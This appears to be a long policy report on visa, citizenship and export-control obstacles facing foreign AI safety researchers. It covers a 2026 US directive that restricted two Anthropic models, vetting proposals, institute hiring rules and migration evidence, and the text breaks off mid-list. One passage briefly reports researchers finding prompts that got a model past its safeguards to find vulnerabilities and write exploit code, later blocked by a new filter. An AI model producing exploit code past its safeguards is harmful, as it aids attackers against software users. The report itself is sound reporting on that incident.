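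The administration says the policy defends free speech. It has accused social-media platforms of suppressing conservative opinions and made the issue part of its foreign policy in Europe and Brazil, as Raymond reports for Reuters. In court, it argued that the policy protects Americans from coercion by foreign officials.

Rubio applied the policy in December 2025 to a former EU regulator and four campaigners and researchers. PolitiFact names the four as Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. Ahmed was threatened with deportation even though he is a lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

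The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it penalises people who favour more moderation but not people who oppose it. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, says some foreign researchers had narrowed or stopped their work for fear of losing a visa. Melford said she had cancelled meetings with colleagues and funders because she couldn't travel to the United States.

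The government could still replace the policy with a narrower one. Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans. internetcases' *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* (2026) explains that the policy failed because its unconstitutional uses, against private researchers and advocates, far outweighed this legitimate use. Boasberg's order leaves the general review of social media in place.

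Officials are not publicly known to have used the policy against anyone for AI safety research. The people Rubio named worked on hate speech, disinformation or platform regulation. But some AI safety jobs look similar on a CV. AI companies employ people to stop chatbots from producing abusive or dangerous material, often under titles such as "trust and safety", and some policy researchers advise governments on regulating online platforms as well as AI. If a higher court revived the policy, these people would be at more risk than someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks. An applicant with such a background should be ready to explain the work in plain terms, since an officer may not know how it differs from the work the policy targets.

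### Anthropic's warning about staff visas

In the registration statement for its planned stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic listed "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" as a risk and said they could follow from its public positions on AI safety and regulation. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that USCIS approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, some of whom may have since left.

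A risk disclosure is not evidence that what it describes has happened. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe what might go wrong, and investors can sue over an important omission, so company lawyers tend to include remote possibilities. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* says the filing doesn't establish that the administration has acted against anyone's visa.

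Anthropic has reason to expect trouble with the government. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to drop limits on certain military uses. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The administration has also directed immigration measures at individual companies, suspending Microsoft, Adobe and several others from the labour-certification programme that most employers need for green cards. Neither event shows that the administration would punish a company's foreign staff for the company's opinions, but a foreign researcher choosing between employers could reasonably ask Anthropic what help it would give if that happened.

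### Results for Darya and Clara

Darya can't currently take a salaried post in the United States, whatever her record or employer. The ban depends on citizenship, so Canadian permanent residence wouldn't change this, but Canadian citizenship would. To qualify for citizenship, she needs 1,095 days in Canada within five years. Each day there before permanent residence counts as half a day, up to a total credit of 365 days. If she becomes a permanent resident in late 2028, she could apply for citizenship in late 2030 and might have a passport in 2031. Under the current exception for dual nationals, she could then enter the United States, and as a Canadian she could ask for TN status at the border.

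Until then she could work for an American organisation from Toronto, if it can legally employ her there and export controls let her use the models she needs. In London she would probably need neither ATAS clearance nor sponsorship with a High Potential Individual visa, but she would need both with a Skilled Worker visa for a research post. In the EU she could apply for a researcher permit, although security checks may delay it.

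Clara has none of these problems in Europe outside Britain. She isn't subject to the American entry ban or ATAS, and Canada may give her an open work permit if she is young enough. To apply for an H-1B, she would still have to make her social-media profiles public. If she spent part of her eight years building moderation tools for a social network, a consular officer would have had to look into that work under the December 2025 cable. German citizenship didn't protect the two founders of HateAid.

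## Foreign nationals' access to frontier models and government institutes

A work visa lets a foreign researcher take a job at an American AI company, but other laws restrict which of the company's models and documents they may see. Britain's ATAS and the American bar on some Chinese researchers take effect before a person arrives, while export controls can affect people who have been in the job for years. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic's foreign staff from two models the company had released three days earlier.

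### Deemed exports

If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a German colleague at the next desk, US law treats this as an export to Germany, called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most export controls, explains in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) that people can release technology by letting someone inspect it or by describing it in speech or writing.

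The rules apply to every "foreign person", which BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* define as anyone except US citizens, green-card holders and protected people such as refugees. H-1B and O-1 visas are temporary, so their holders remain foreign persons however long they stay. Once Clara or Asha had a green card, probably not before 2030, her employer would no longer need an export licence to show her anything the rules cover.

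The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. A company might therefore be allowed to show a file to Clara but not to a Chinese colleague. The regulations in BIS's *Part 734* exclude published information and the results of fundamental research (roughly, research that people are free to publish), so most AI safety papers fall outside the controls. Someone who signs a confidentiality agreement to test an unreleased model may lose this protection.

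The control list no longer has an entry specifically for AI models. BIS created one in January 2025 for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally removed the entry, effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A model's answers can contain controlled information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which could release such information to whoever runs them. A safety researcher who tries to get weapons advice out of a model is therefore more exposed to the rules on controlled information than an engineer who works on the app's design.

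An employer must apply for a separate licence for each affected employee. Each application must include the employee's passport, visa and work authorisation, a CV that explains any gaps, and a plan for keeping the technology from others. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users and the employer accepts its conditions. The employee cannot take part in the controlled work while the application is pending.

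Which nationality counts for Darya depends on which US export rules apply. The ordinary export regulations normally go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Under these, she counts as Iranian now but would generally count as Canadian once she became a permanent resident of Canada, though the American entry ban would still keep her out of the United States. The separate regulations on military technology consider every citizenship a person holds or has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, so under those she would still count as Iranian even with a Canadian passport. Moving to Toronto doesn't avoid the problem, because US rules also cover releasing American technology to third-country nationals abroad.

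### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber-defence.

Researchers at Amazon found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

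On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring an individual licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

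Anthropic confirmed that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Immigration status determined which Anthropic staff the order covered. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent immigrant researcher there, could no longer use the company's newest models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that he holds a green card and was therefore exempt. Anthropic declined to discuss individual employees.

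ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that by 15 June a group of cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure for controls on emerging technology.

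The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place for another four days. During that time, an Anthropic researcher on an H-1B could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That made some sense for cyber-defence, but it shows that the restrictions had little to do with how dangerous each model was.

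On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to cooperate more closely with the government and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It restored general access on 1 July.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

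The Commerce Department often privately tells companies that they need a licence for a particular customer or use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter also relied on an unusual idea of an export. A deemed export requires the release of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release, and BIS has previously said that potential access to technology doesn't count as one. The regulation that Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals.

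The government's best reply is that a user might extract much of what makes a model valuable without seeing its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers (distillation). The counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is that the deemed-export rule excludes finished software programs, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from them.

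This is a good defence for customers but a weaker one for some safety researchers. Giving an employee direct access to model weights probably counts as a release. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need the weights, so the government has a stronger legal basis for restricting their access than the public's.

The government hasn't given up the power it claimed. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, according to S&P Global (2026).

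In November BIS also issued a rule restricting remote use of advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this departs from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power over the internet isn't an export. The rule concerns chips, but government lawyers could cite the change of policy if they restrict access to a model again.

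### Security and the safety workforce

There is a real security argument for limiting what some employees can see. Staff at AI companies may use more capable and less restricted models than the public versions. A few employees could copy the weights or switch off safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit them or threaten their families. Employers already hold their staff's immigration documents, so they can quickly apply a rule based on nationality.

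But nationality is a crude test of whether someone will steal a model. The June letter applied equally to Clara and to an officer in Chinese military intelligence, but not to an American employee with large debts who might sell secrets.

A permanent rule of this kind could exclude many researchers. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That overstates the number at risk, because many must be citizens or green-card holders. Anthropic's 219 H-1B approvals are a better guide to how many people the rule could affect at one company, although some of those people may now have green cards.

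Safety teams could lose more than other teams, because their work often requires access to a model before the company has finished its safeguards. If foreign staff couldn't take part, the company would have fewer people to look for problems in the weeks before release. Sending foreign staff to its London office wouldn't help under an order like the one in June, which applied worldwide.

According to Just Security, The Information reported that some officials had suggested a permanent rule barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept it out of an executive order in June.

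### Risk-based vetting

Just Security instead proposes checking each person according to the harm they could do. Defence contractors and chip manufacturers already use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and how the company will enforce the limits. An AI company could adapt these plans and log staff prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs.

| Access | Proposed check |
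|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| People who use unreleased models or run weapons or cyber tests | Review of travel, contacts and financial ties with countries of concern |
| People who could move model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria like those for a government security clearance, and continuing checks |

Asha would face the second check if she tested unreleased models. Clara might face the third if she worked on the security of the weights, even though she has no research record.

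The proposal is better than a ban because it lets most people keep working and focuses on the few who could do serious damage. Nationality would still matter, because the second check borrows from the rules on military technology, which count regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals as warning signs. Under that check, an Iranian researcher who phones her parents every week could look riskier than a German researcher who does the same.

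Vetting also can't replace a licence where the law requires one. Government policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals under the military technology regulations, so Just Security accepts that companies may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

In California, an employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on an applicant must describe the inquiry to the applicant, get their written permission and let them ask for a copy. A critic told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer doesn't want to show a suspected spy what it knows.

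The federal government could help by doing the sensitive checks itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump gave several departments until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with "personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't require any agency to offer it or any company to use it.

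If the government keeps the evidence and gives the company only a recommendation, an employee who fails may never find out why. A fair system would need a way to appeal, particularly for people whose visas depend on the job. It should also cover nonprofits such as METR that test models before release, because the memorandum mentions only private-sector companies.

### Jobs at the government institutes

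Government institutes have their own rules on citizenship and security clearance, in addition to any visa requirement. The conditions below are based mainly on the institutes' recruitment up to 2025 and the general rules for public employees. Clearance requirements vary between jobs, so applicants should check the current advertisement.

The **UK AI Security Institute**'s job advertisements have encouraged people of any nationality to apply, even if they don't meet the usual Civil Service nationality rules. Those rules admit British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with permission to work in Britain, and EU citizens who kept their rights after Brexit, among others. Asha meets them once she has a visa, because India is in the Commonwealth. Clara doesn't, so the institute would have to make an exception for her.

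All recruits need a basic check of their identity, right to work and criminal record. The institute also says it strongly prefers people who can get Counter-Terrorist Check clearance, which normally requires three years' residence in Britain. The next level, Security Check, normally requires five. A researcher who has just arrived on a visa may therefore be a weaker candidate than a less experienced one who has lived in Britain for years.

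**US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.** The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose jobs normally require US citizenship. A 1976 executive order generally limits the competitive civil service to US citizens and nationals, so a green card isn't enough. NIST has hosted foreign guest researchers after a security review, but they aren't employees and may have difficulty getting access to unreleased models.

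The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which normally hires only citizens of EU member states for staff posts. Candidates need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Clara could apply if she has the degree that most specialist posts require. A Blue Card doesn't help the other three, because it lets them work but doesn't make them EU citizens. They could apply for the Commission's five-month paid traineeship, which has a limited number of places for non-EU citizens, but they couldn't count on a placement in the AI Office. Staff who handle classified information also need a security clearance, for which their own country's authorities investigate them.

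The Canadian AI Safety Institute is part of the federal industry department. In open competitions for federal jobs, veterans get first preference, followed by citizens and permanent residents. People living in Canada on work permits can often apply, but they are unlikely to be chosen over a qualified citizen. Every recruit needs at least reliability status, for which officials normally check the recruit's past five years. Darya's years in Canada should make that check easier.

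Darya may have a better chance in the institute's outside research programme, run by CIFAR, a Canadian research charity. The programme funds projects at universities, which can employ researchers without a civil service competition.

| | United Kingdom | United States | EU | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes, with a visa | No | Traineeship only | Unlikely unless she already lives there |
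| Bruno | Only as an exception, and his record is thin | No | Traineeship only | Unlikely unless he already lives there |
| Clara | Only as an exception | No | Yes | Unlikely unless she already lives there |
| Darya | Only as an exception | No | Traineeship only | Yes, but citizens and permanent residents have priority |

Britain is the most open of the four to foreign applicants. The EU is the best choice for Clara, but its staff posts are closed to most foreigners who have moved there.

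### Early access from outside the United States

A nonprofit in London or Berlin that tests American models depends on the developer's permission and, since June 2026, on the US government not blocking its access. The definition of a foreign person includes organisations not incorporated in the United States, so a London charity would have needed a licence in June even if all its staff were American.

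The wording of the June letter also covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. When the government began to lift the controls, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. On 30 June, the company was still negotiating access for international partners.

The government has since become more involved in choosing who gets early access. The June executive order lets developers voluntarily give federal officials a model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two people familiar with the matter say in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials are deciding which organisations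 can use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

A foreign nonprofit may therefore have to satisfy both the developer and the US government. An American branch would help only partly, since its foreign staff would still be foreign persons. Working with an organisation the government already trusts would be more useful. The 26 June letter allowed approved organisations to give their foreign employees access, but didn't extend this to outside collaborators.

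The nonprofit could also reduce its dependence on any one company by arranging access to models from several developers, although the US government could restrict all the American ones. Models whose weights anyone can download are less exposed to such restrictions, because export rules generally exclude published technology. They are good enough for much research on how models work, but studying them can't establish whether an unreleased American model is dangerous.

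Both models were unavailable to most users for nearly three weeks in June, which is more than a fifth of a 12-week fellowship. A nonprofit that plans a project around early access should agree with its funder beforehand on what the researchers will do if that access stops.

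## Evidence on how far visa rules change where researchers go

Visa rules affect where researchers work, but the available jobs seem to matter more. The evidence comes from surveys that ask researchers where they might go, counts of people who have moved, and studies of where companies hire when they can't get enough visas. Almost all of it is about AI researchers or skilled workers in general, and some of it applies poorly to AI safety.

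### What AI researchers said in 2019

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) completed the survey in September and October 2019. Respondents named the countries they thought they had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years. They also said whether visa problems for foreign researchers and students were a serious obstacle to AI research where they lived.

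| Country | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who called visas a serious problem | Respondents living there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 69% | 209 |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% | 54 |
| Canada | 28% | 29% | 22 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 10–18% | 22 |
| France | 16% | 10–18% | 25 |
| China | 10% | 16% | 21 |

Respondents could name several countries, and a 25% chance of moving is much weaker than a plan to move. If everyone who named the United States had exactly that chance, about 15% of the non-residents would have moved there by late 2022. The survey had a single round, so it didn't measure how many moved.

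Researchers in the United States complained most about visas but were the least likely to consider leaving. Of them, 37% named no country they might move to, compared with 14% to 17% in Britain and Canada.

Respondents could also tick any number of factors that mattered when they thought about moving. Professional opportunities came first with 91%, followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and personal relations (60%). Ease of immigration, or incentives to immigrate, came fifth with 47%. Only 24% ticked immigration difficulties in the country where they already lived, but many respondents were probably citizens there and had none. Among those living in the United States who had taken their first degree elsewhere, 40% ticked such difficulties.

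A tick records that a factor matters but not how much, so the ticks don't show that visas matter half as much as jobs. A visa refusal can stop a move that is attractive in every other way. Darya might well put professional opportunities first, but she still couldn't take a job in Berkeley.

Researchers in the United States clearly complained about visas more than those in Britain or Canada, but the gap between Britain and Canada could be chance. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way for the American figure, 13 for the British and 19 for the Canadian, which comes from only 22 respondents. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people in some countries may have seen fewer visa problems because employers there had less need of foreign researchers.

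The survey is better evidence of conditions in autumn 2019 than of conditions today. Britain was still in the EU, so the 44% who saw a serious visa problem there did so when EU citizens could still move in freely. Anthropic didn't exist yet, the H-1B lottery didn't favour people with higher wage levels, and there was no $100,000 H-1B payment.

More recent surveys mostly cover scientists in general. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled its readers in the United States, and about three quarters of the roughly 1,600 who answered said they were considering leaving. The true share was probably lower, because people who are angry or worried are more likely to answer such a poll. People can also think highly of a country's science without planning to move there. In a 2012 *Nature* poll described by Zwetsloot and colleagues, more than 60% of 2,314 readers expected China to have the best biological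 and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there.

### Why people left

People who have already moved can give better evidence than people who might. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot's 2020 survey covered AI PhD graduates of leading American universities. Among those who had left the country, 58% said job opportunities were highly relevant to the decision, 57% said the same of family and friends abroad, and 33% said the same of the US immigration system.

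A third is a large share for a single cause, especially since these graduates had already got through the student visa system and could legally look for work after their degrees. But the survey doesn't show how many would have stayed under easier rules, because each person could give several reasons. It also leaves out everyone who never got to an American university, some perhaps because of visa problems.

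The same researchers found that 60% of non-citizens living in the United States had experienced significant problems with its immigration system. Among graduates who had moved to a country where they weren't citizens, only 12% reported such problems with that country's system. Both groups had experienced the American system, so the comparison is fairer than one between unrelated groups in different countries. Still, people who moved abroad may have chosen countries where they expected few problems.

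### Moves into and out of the four jurisdictions

The newest figures on actual moves come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index. It uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI researchers and developers outside China by their papers, datasets and models. The chapter reports net flow (people moving to a country minus people leaving it) as a 12-month average, apparently of monthly counts, so the yearly figures below are that average multiplied by 12.

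| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Average net flow | Implied yearly gain or loss | Share of the country's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | +312 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | +62 | +0.18% |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 | +1 | About 0% |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | −29 | −0.06% |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | −85 | −0.27% |

The United States still gained more people than any other country, although Britain gained slightly more for its size. The eight EU countries in the data lost about 14 people in total. Germany and Canada both lost people, even though Germany offers quick permanent residence and Canada has a fast work permit for engineers. Generous rules alone evidently aren't enough to ensure a net gain. Canadians' easy access to American jobs under TN status may even add to Canada's losses.

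All these gains and losses are tiny compared with the number of researchers already in each country, but they are net figures, so many more people may have moved. A country that gains 1,000 people and loses 1,000 has a net flow of zero, the same as one where nobody moves.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. This is the best-known number in the chapter, but the chapter's only series is net flow (arrivals minus departures), and Stanford HAI illustrates the claim on its website with a net flow chart. If the 89% refers to net flow, part of the fall could come from more people leaving. For example, if 400 people arrive each month and 75 leave, net flow is 325. If departures then rise to 374, net flow falls to 26 with no change in arrivals.

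The timing suggests that recent visa policy isn't the main cause. The average American gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the 80% fall in the last year refers to the same series, the figure for 2024 was about 130, so roughly two thirds of the decline since the peak came before 2025. The annual H-1B limit didn't change in those years, and the $100,000 payment began only in late September 2025. Technology companies cut many jobs in 2022 and 2023, which could explain part of the earlier decline. The further fall in 2025 fits better with the new administration's policies, but the data can't separate the effect of visas from the effects of research cuts, politics or better offers elsewhere.

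Zeki's data also leave out China, the home country of many AI researchers in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. Arrivals could still have fallen sharply, because people with established careers, and often green cards, have good reasons to stay.

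CNN counted at least 85 scientists who left the United States for China in 2025, most of them Chinese-born, according to Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026). That count covers all the sciences and probably misses people whose moves never made the news.

### Where companies hire when visas run out

The strongest evidence that visa rules affect where work is done comes from research on companies. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) uses two natural experiments, in which outside events limited visas for some companies more than others.

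The annual H-1B limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, when a temporary increase expired. Glennon's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (NBER, 2020) compares American multinationals that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with those that hadn't. It finds that after the limit fell, the heavy users increased employment at the businesses they own abroad by 27% more than the others.

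Companies that used the visa heavily might have been expanding abroad faster anyway, but the effect remained when Glennon compared companies within the same industry and allowed for their growth in the 1990s. An immigration lawyer told her that clients hadn't expected the lower limit to matter, so they had little reason to prepare for it.

The second experiment is more convincing because it relies on chance. In 2007 and 2008 the government received far more H-1B petitions than it had places for and chose among them at random, so some companies happened to lose more workers than others. Glennon found that a shortfall equal to 1% of a company's American workforce, such as ten H-1B workers at a company with 1,000 American employees, raised the growth rate of employment at foreign affiliates by 12% to 16%.

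This works out at about three jobs abroad for every ten H-1B positions that a company couldn't fill. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out new companies that planned to hire abroad from the start and affiliates in countries where a company had none before. The extra jobs were mostly in Canada, India and China. India and China had many of the workers the companies wanted, while Canada was close and made it easier to bring in people from elsewhere.

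The response to the 2004 cut came mainly from the companies that used H-1B visas most, particularly those that did a lot of research. Heavy users were 6% more likely than non-users to start research and development in a new country, among the 25 countries with the most activity. Glennon published the study in *Management Science* in 2024, but it describes how companies behaved in the 2000s and early 2010s. Remote work has since become much easier, which could make the effect larger today.

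The study doesn't show that the rejected workers moved. A company that fails to bring an engineer from Bangalore to California might hire that person in Vancouver, or hire someone else in Bangalore. The two options may be equally good for the company, but the engineer gets a job only in the first case.

Other economists have used the H-1B lottery to study its effect on employers. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found that start-ups with better luck in the lottery were more likely to receive venture capital and to go public or be sold successfully. Doran, Gelber and Isen, who looked at a wider range of companies, found little effect on patents and some evidence that H-1B workers replaced other staff. Going without a researcher may harm a start-up more than an established business, which would help explain the difference. Neither study follows the candidates who lost, so they can't show whether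 those candidates went home, moved to London or found another way to stay.

Canada's 2023 offer to H-1B holders drew 10,000 applications in two days, which shows that many people wanted an alternative to their American visas. It doesn't show how many moved, because someone could apply as insurance against losing their job and stay in the United States. To measure the effect on migration, the government would need to count how many successful applicants moved to Canada and how many were still there a few years later.

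Employers also seem to have responded to the $100,000 payment. Very few paid it in the first months, so most either changed their plans or waited. It isn't known how many hired abroad instead, and some may have recruited students already in the United States, for whom no payment was due.

Anthropic and OpenAI can respond as the multinationals Glennon studied did, since both have offices in London. A candidate who loses the H-1B lottery in March could start there within a few months. The two companies' expansion in London in 2026 may have had other causes, since London already had DeepMind's researchers to recruit from and both companies have European customers. No one can judge whether visas caused it unless the companies publish how many of their London employees first tried for an American visa.

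### Results of the recruitment funds

Since 2025, European governments have been trying to attract researchers, especially from the United States. Their schemes mostly pay for salaries, laboratories and research teams, so they test the effect of money more than that of visa rules.

Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund aims to bring in 60 to 80 people over five years, including members of researchers' teams, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person. In June 2026 the government named ten new recruits, after announcing eight earlier, and said all 12 participating institutions had now recruited someone. UK Government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK* lists five who came from American universities, including one who was returning to Britain after more than a decade away.

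Eighteen researchers in about a year is reasonable progress, particularly if they bring teams. But none of the ten is described as working on AI safety. The closest use AI in energy systems, study how humans interact with computers, or combine AI with quantum computing. An independent safety charity can't use the fund to recruit, because the money goes to the 12 chosen universities and research institutes.

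The EU's Choose Europe initiative is much larger. On 3 December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised its EU funding to €1.85 billion, from €500 million at its launch in May 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* reports that applications for the main EU postdoctoral fellowships doubled in two years to 21,627. Applications from outside the European research system rose by 149% and made up more than 40% of the total.

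Tech.eu's *Choose Europe* (2026) points out that applications measure interest but don't show whether Europe can attract and keep researchers. Funders approve far fewer applications than they receive.

| Grant round or scheme | Applications | Winners from outside Europe |
|---|---|---|
| ERC Advanced Grants, June 2026 | 164 from outside Europe, up from 44 | 13 of 319, up from 4 |
| ERC Starting Grants, September 2026 | 4,807 from everywhere, up from 3,928 | 21 of 421, up from 11 |
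| Choose France for Science, February 2026 | Not reported | 41 of 46, all from the United States |

The European Research Council (ERC) gives Advanced Grants to senior researchers. Its *ERC Advanced Grants* (2026) reports that winners who move to Europe can ask for up to €2 million extra to set up a laboratory or team. Seven of the 13 winners who were moving did so. Researchers can hold the grants in the EU and in other countries that have joined its research programme. Britain hosted 62 of the 319 Advanced Grants, more than any other country.

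The applicants from outside Europe had a success rate of 7.9%, compared with 9.6% for all applicants. So more than nine in ten of them didn't get the funding, whatever the visa rules were, though some may have moved anyway with other funding.

Twenty-one winners of European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grants will move from the United States and Canada, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists*. The ERC's *ERC Starting Grants* (2026) refers to "European researchers" who applied from abroad, so at least some of the 21 are probably EU citizens going home. They don't need a visa, and presumably they previously lacked a good enough job to return to.

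The Commission also counts more than 1,500 researchers selected by national and regional schemes. Only 340 of them won support from schemes that governments launched or expanded in 2025 to attract people from abroad. The total may include many who already lived in Europe.

Times Higher Education's *US representation almost doubles among ERC team grant winners* (2025) reports that the number of US-based researchers in winning Synergy Grant teams rose from 12 to 21. One member of each team can stay outside Europe, so a US-based researcher can win without moving. The EU has funded 16 projects that offer longer research careers, but according to the European Commission's *MSCA funds 16 projects to strengthen long-term research careers in Europe*, the first jobs were expected to appear only between September 2026 and early 2027, so it is too early to know who will take them.

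### How far this applies to AI safety researchers

There seems to be no survey of why AI safety researchers move, and no count of their moves between countries. About half of MATS fellows are international, so many foreigners get in, but that figure leaves out those who gave up or never applied. Stories of individual researchers, such as the Canadian who decided to stay at home and work online, don't show how common such decisions are.

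The location of jobs probably affects where researchers go even more in AI safety than in AI generally. A computer-vision researcher who can't get an American visa can find good employers in dozens of cities, but someone who wants to test unreleased frontier models has only a few possible employers, most of them in the Bay Area or London. If that person can't get a visa for the US or the UK, easy immigration to a third country may not help, because the job isn't there. They may work remotely or leave the field instead, and neither would show up in migration data.

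The 2019 survey also covers only part of the safety workforce. Asha could have been in the sample if she had published early enough, but Clara and Bruno couldn't, since neither has a main-conference paper. Visa rules probably limit newcomers like Bruno more than they limited the survey's respondents, because newcomers have fewer offers and rarely have an employer willing to spend months on an application.

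Glennon's findings apply best to the AI companies. A research nonprofit with one office in Berkeley has no foreign affiliate to hire through, and setting one up for a single person would be expensive. It is also exempt from the H-1B lottery, so it faces a different constraint from the companies in the study. If a consulate refuses its candidate, the nonprofit may hire someone already in the United States or let the candidate work from abroad as a contractor.

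The recruitment funds' results are the least relevant to safety work, because the funds favour people with long academic records who want to run a university laboratory. Many safety researchers are in their twenties and want to join a small team. The results do suggest that well-paid posts can attract established researchers across the Atlantic, which may be useful to a university that wants to start a safety group.

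Fellowship programmes could produce much better evidence from records they already have. MATS or GovAI could compare applicants with similar scores who did and didn't need a visa, looking at how many accepted a place, where they worked and whether they were still in the field two years later. The two groups would also differ in ways such as income and distance from home, so the programme would need to compare people from similar backgrounds. It should include applicants who declined or withdrew, since a survey of participants would miss everyone the visa rules had kept away.

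## Whether an AI safety organisation should locate where immigration law is most open

Glennon found that companies that can't get enough American visas hire some people abroad instead. A safety organisation could go further and base itself where foreign researchers can most easily get permission to work. The argument for doing so has five premises.

1. Strong candidates live all over the world.
2. They do better work when they share an office.
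3. Visa rules keep a large share of them out of the organisation's present location.
4. Another country would admit them.
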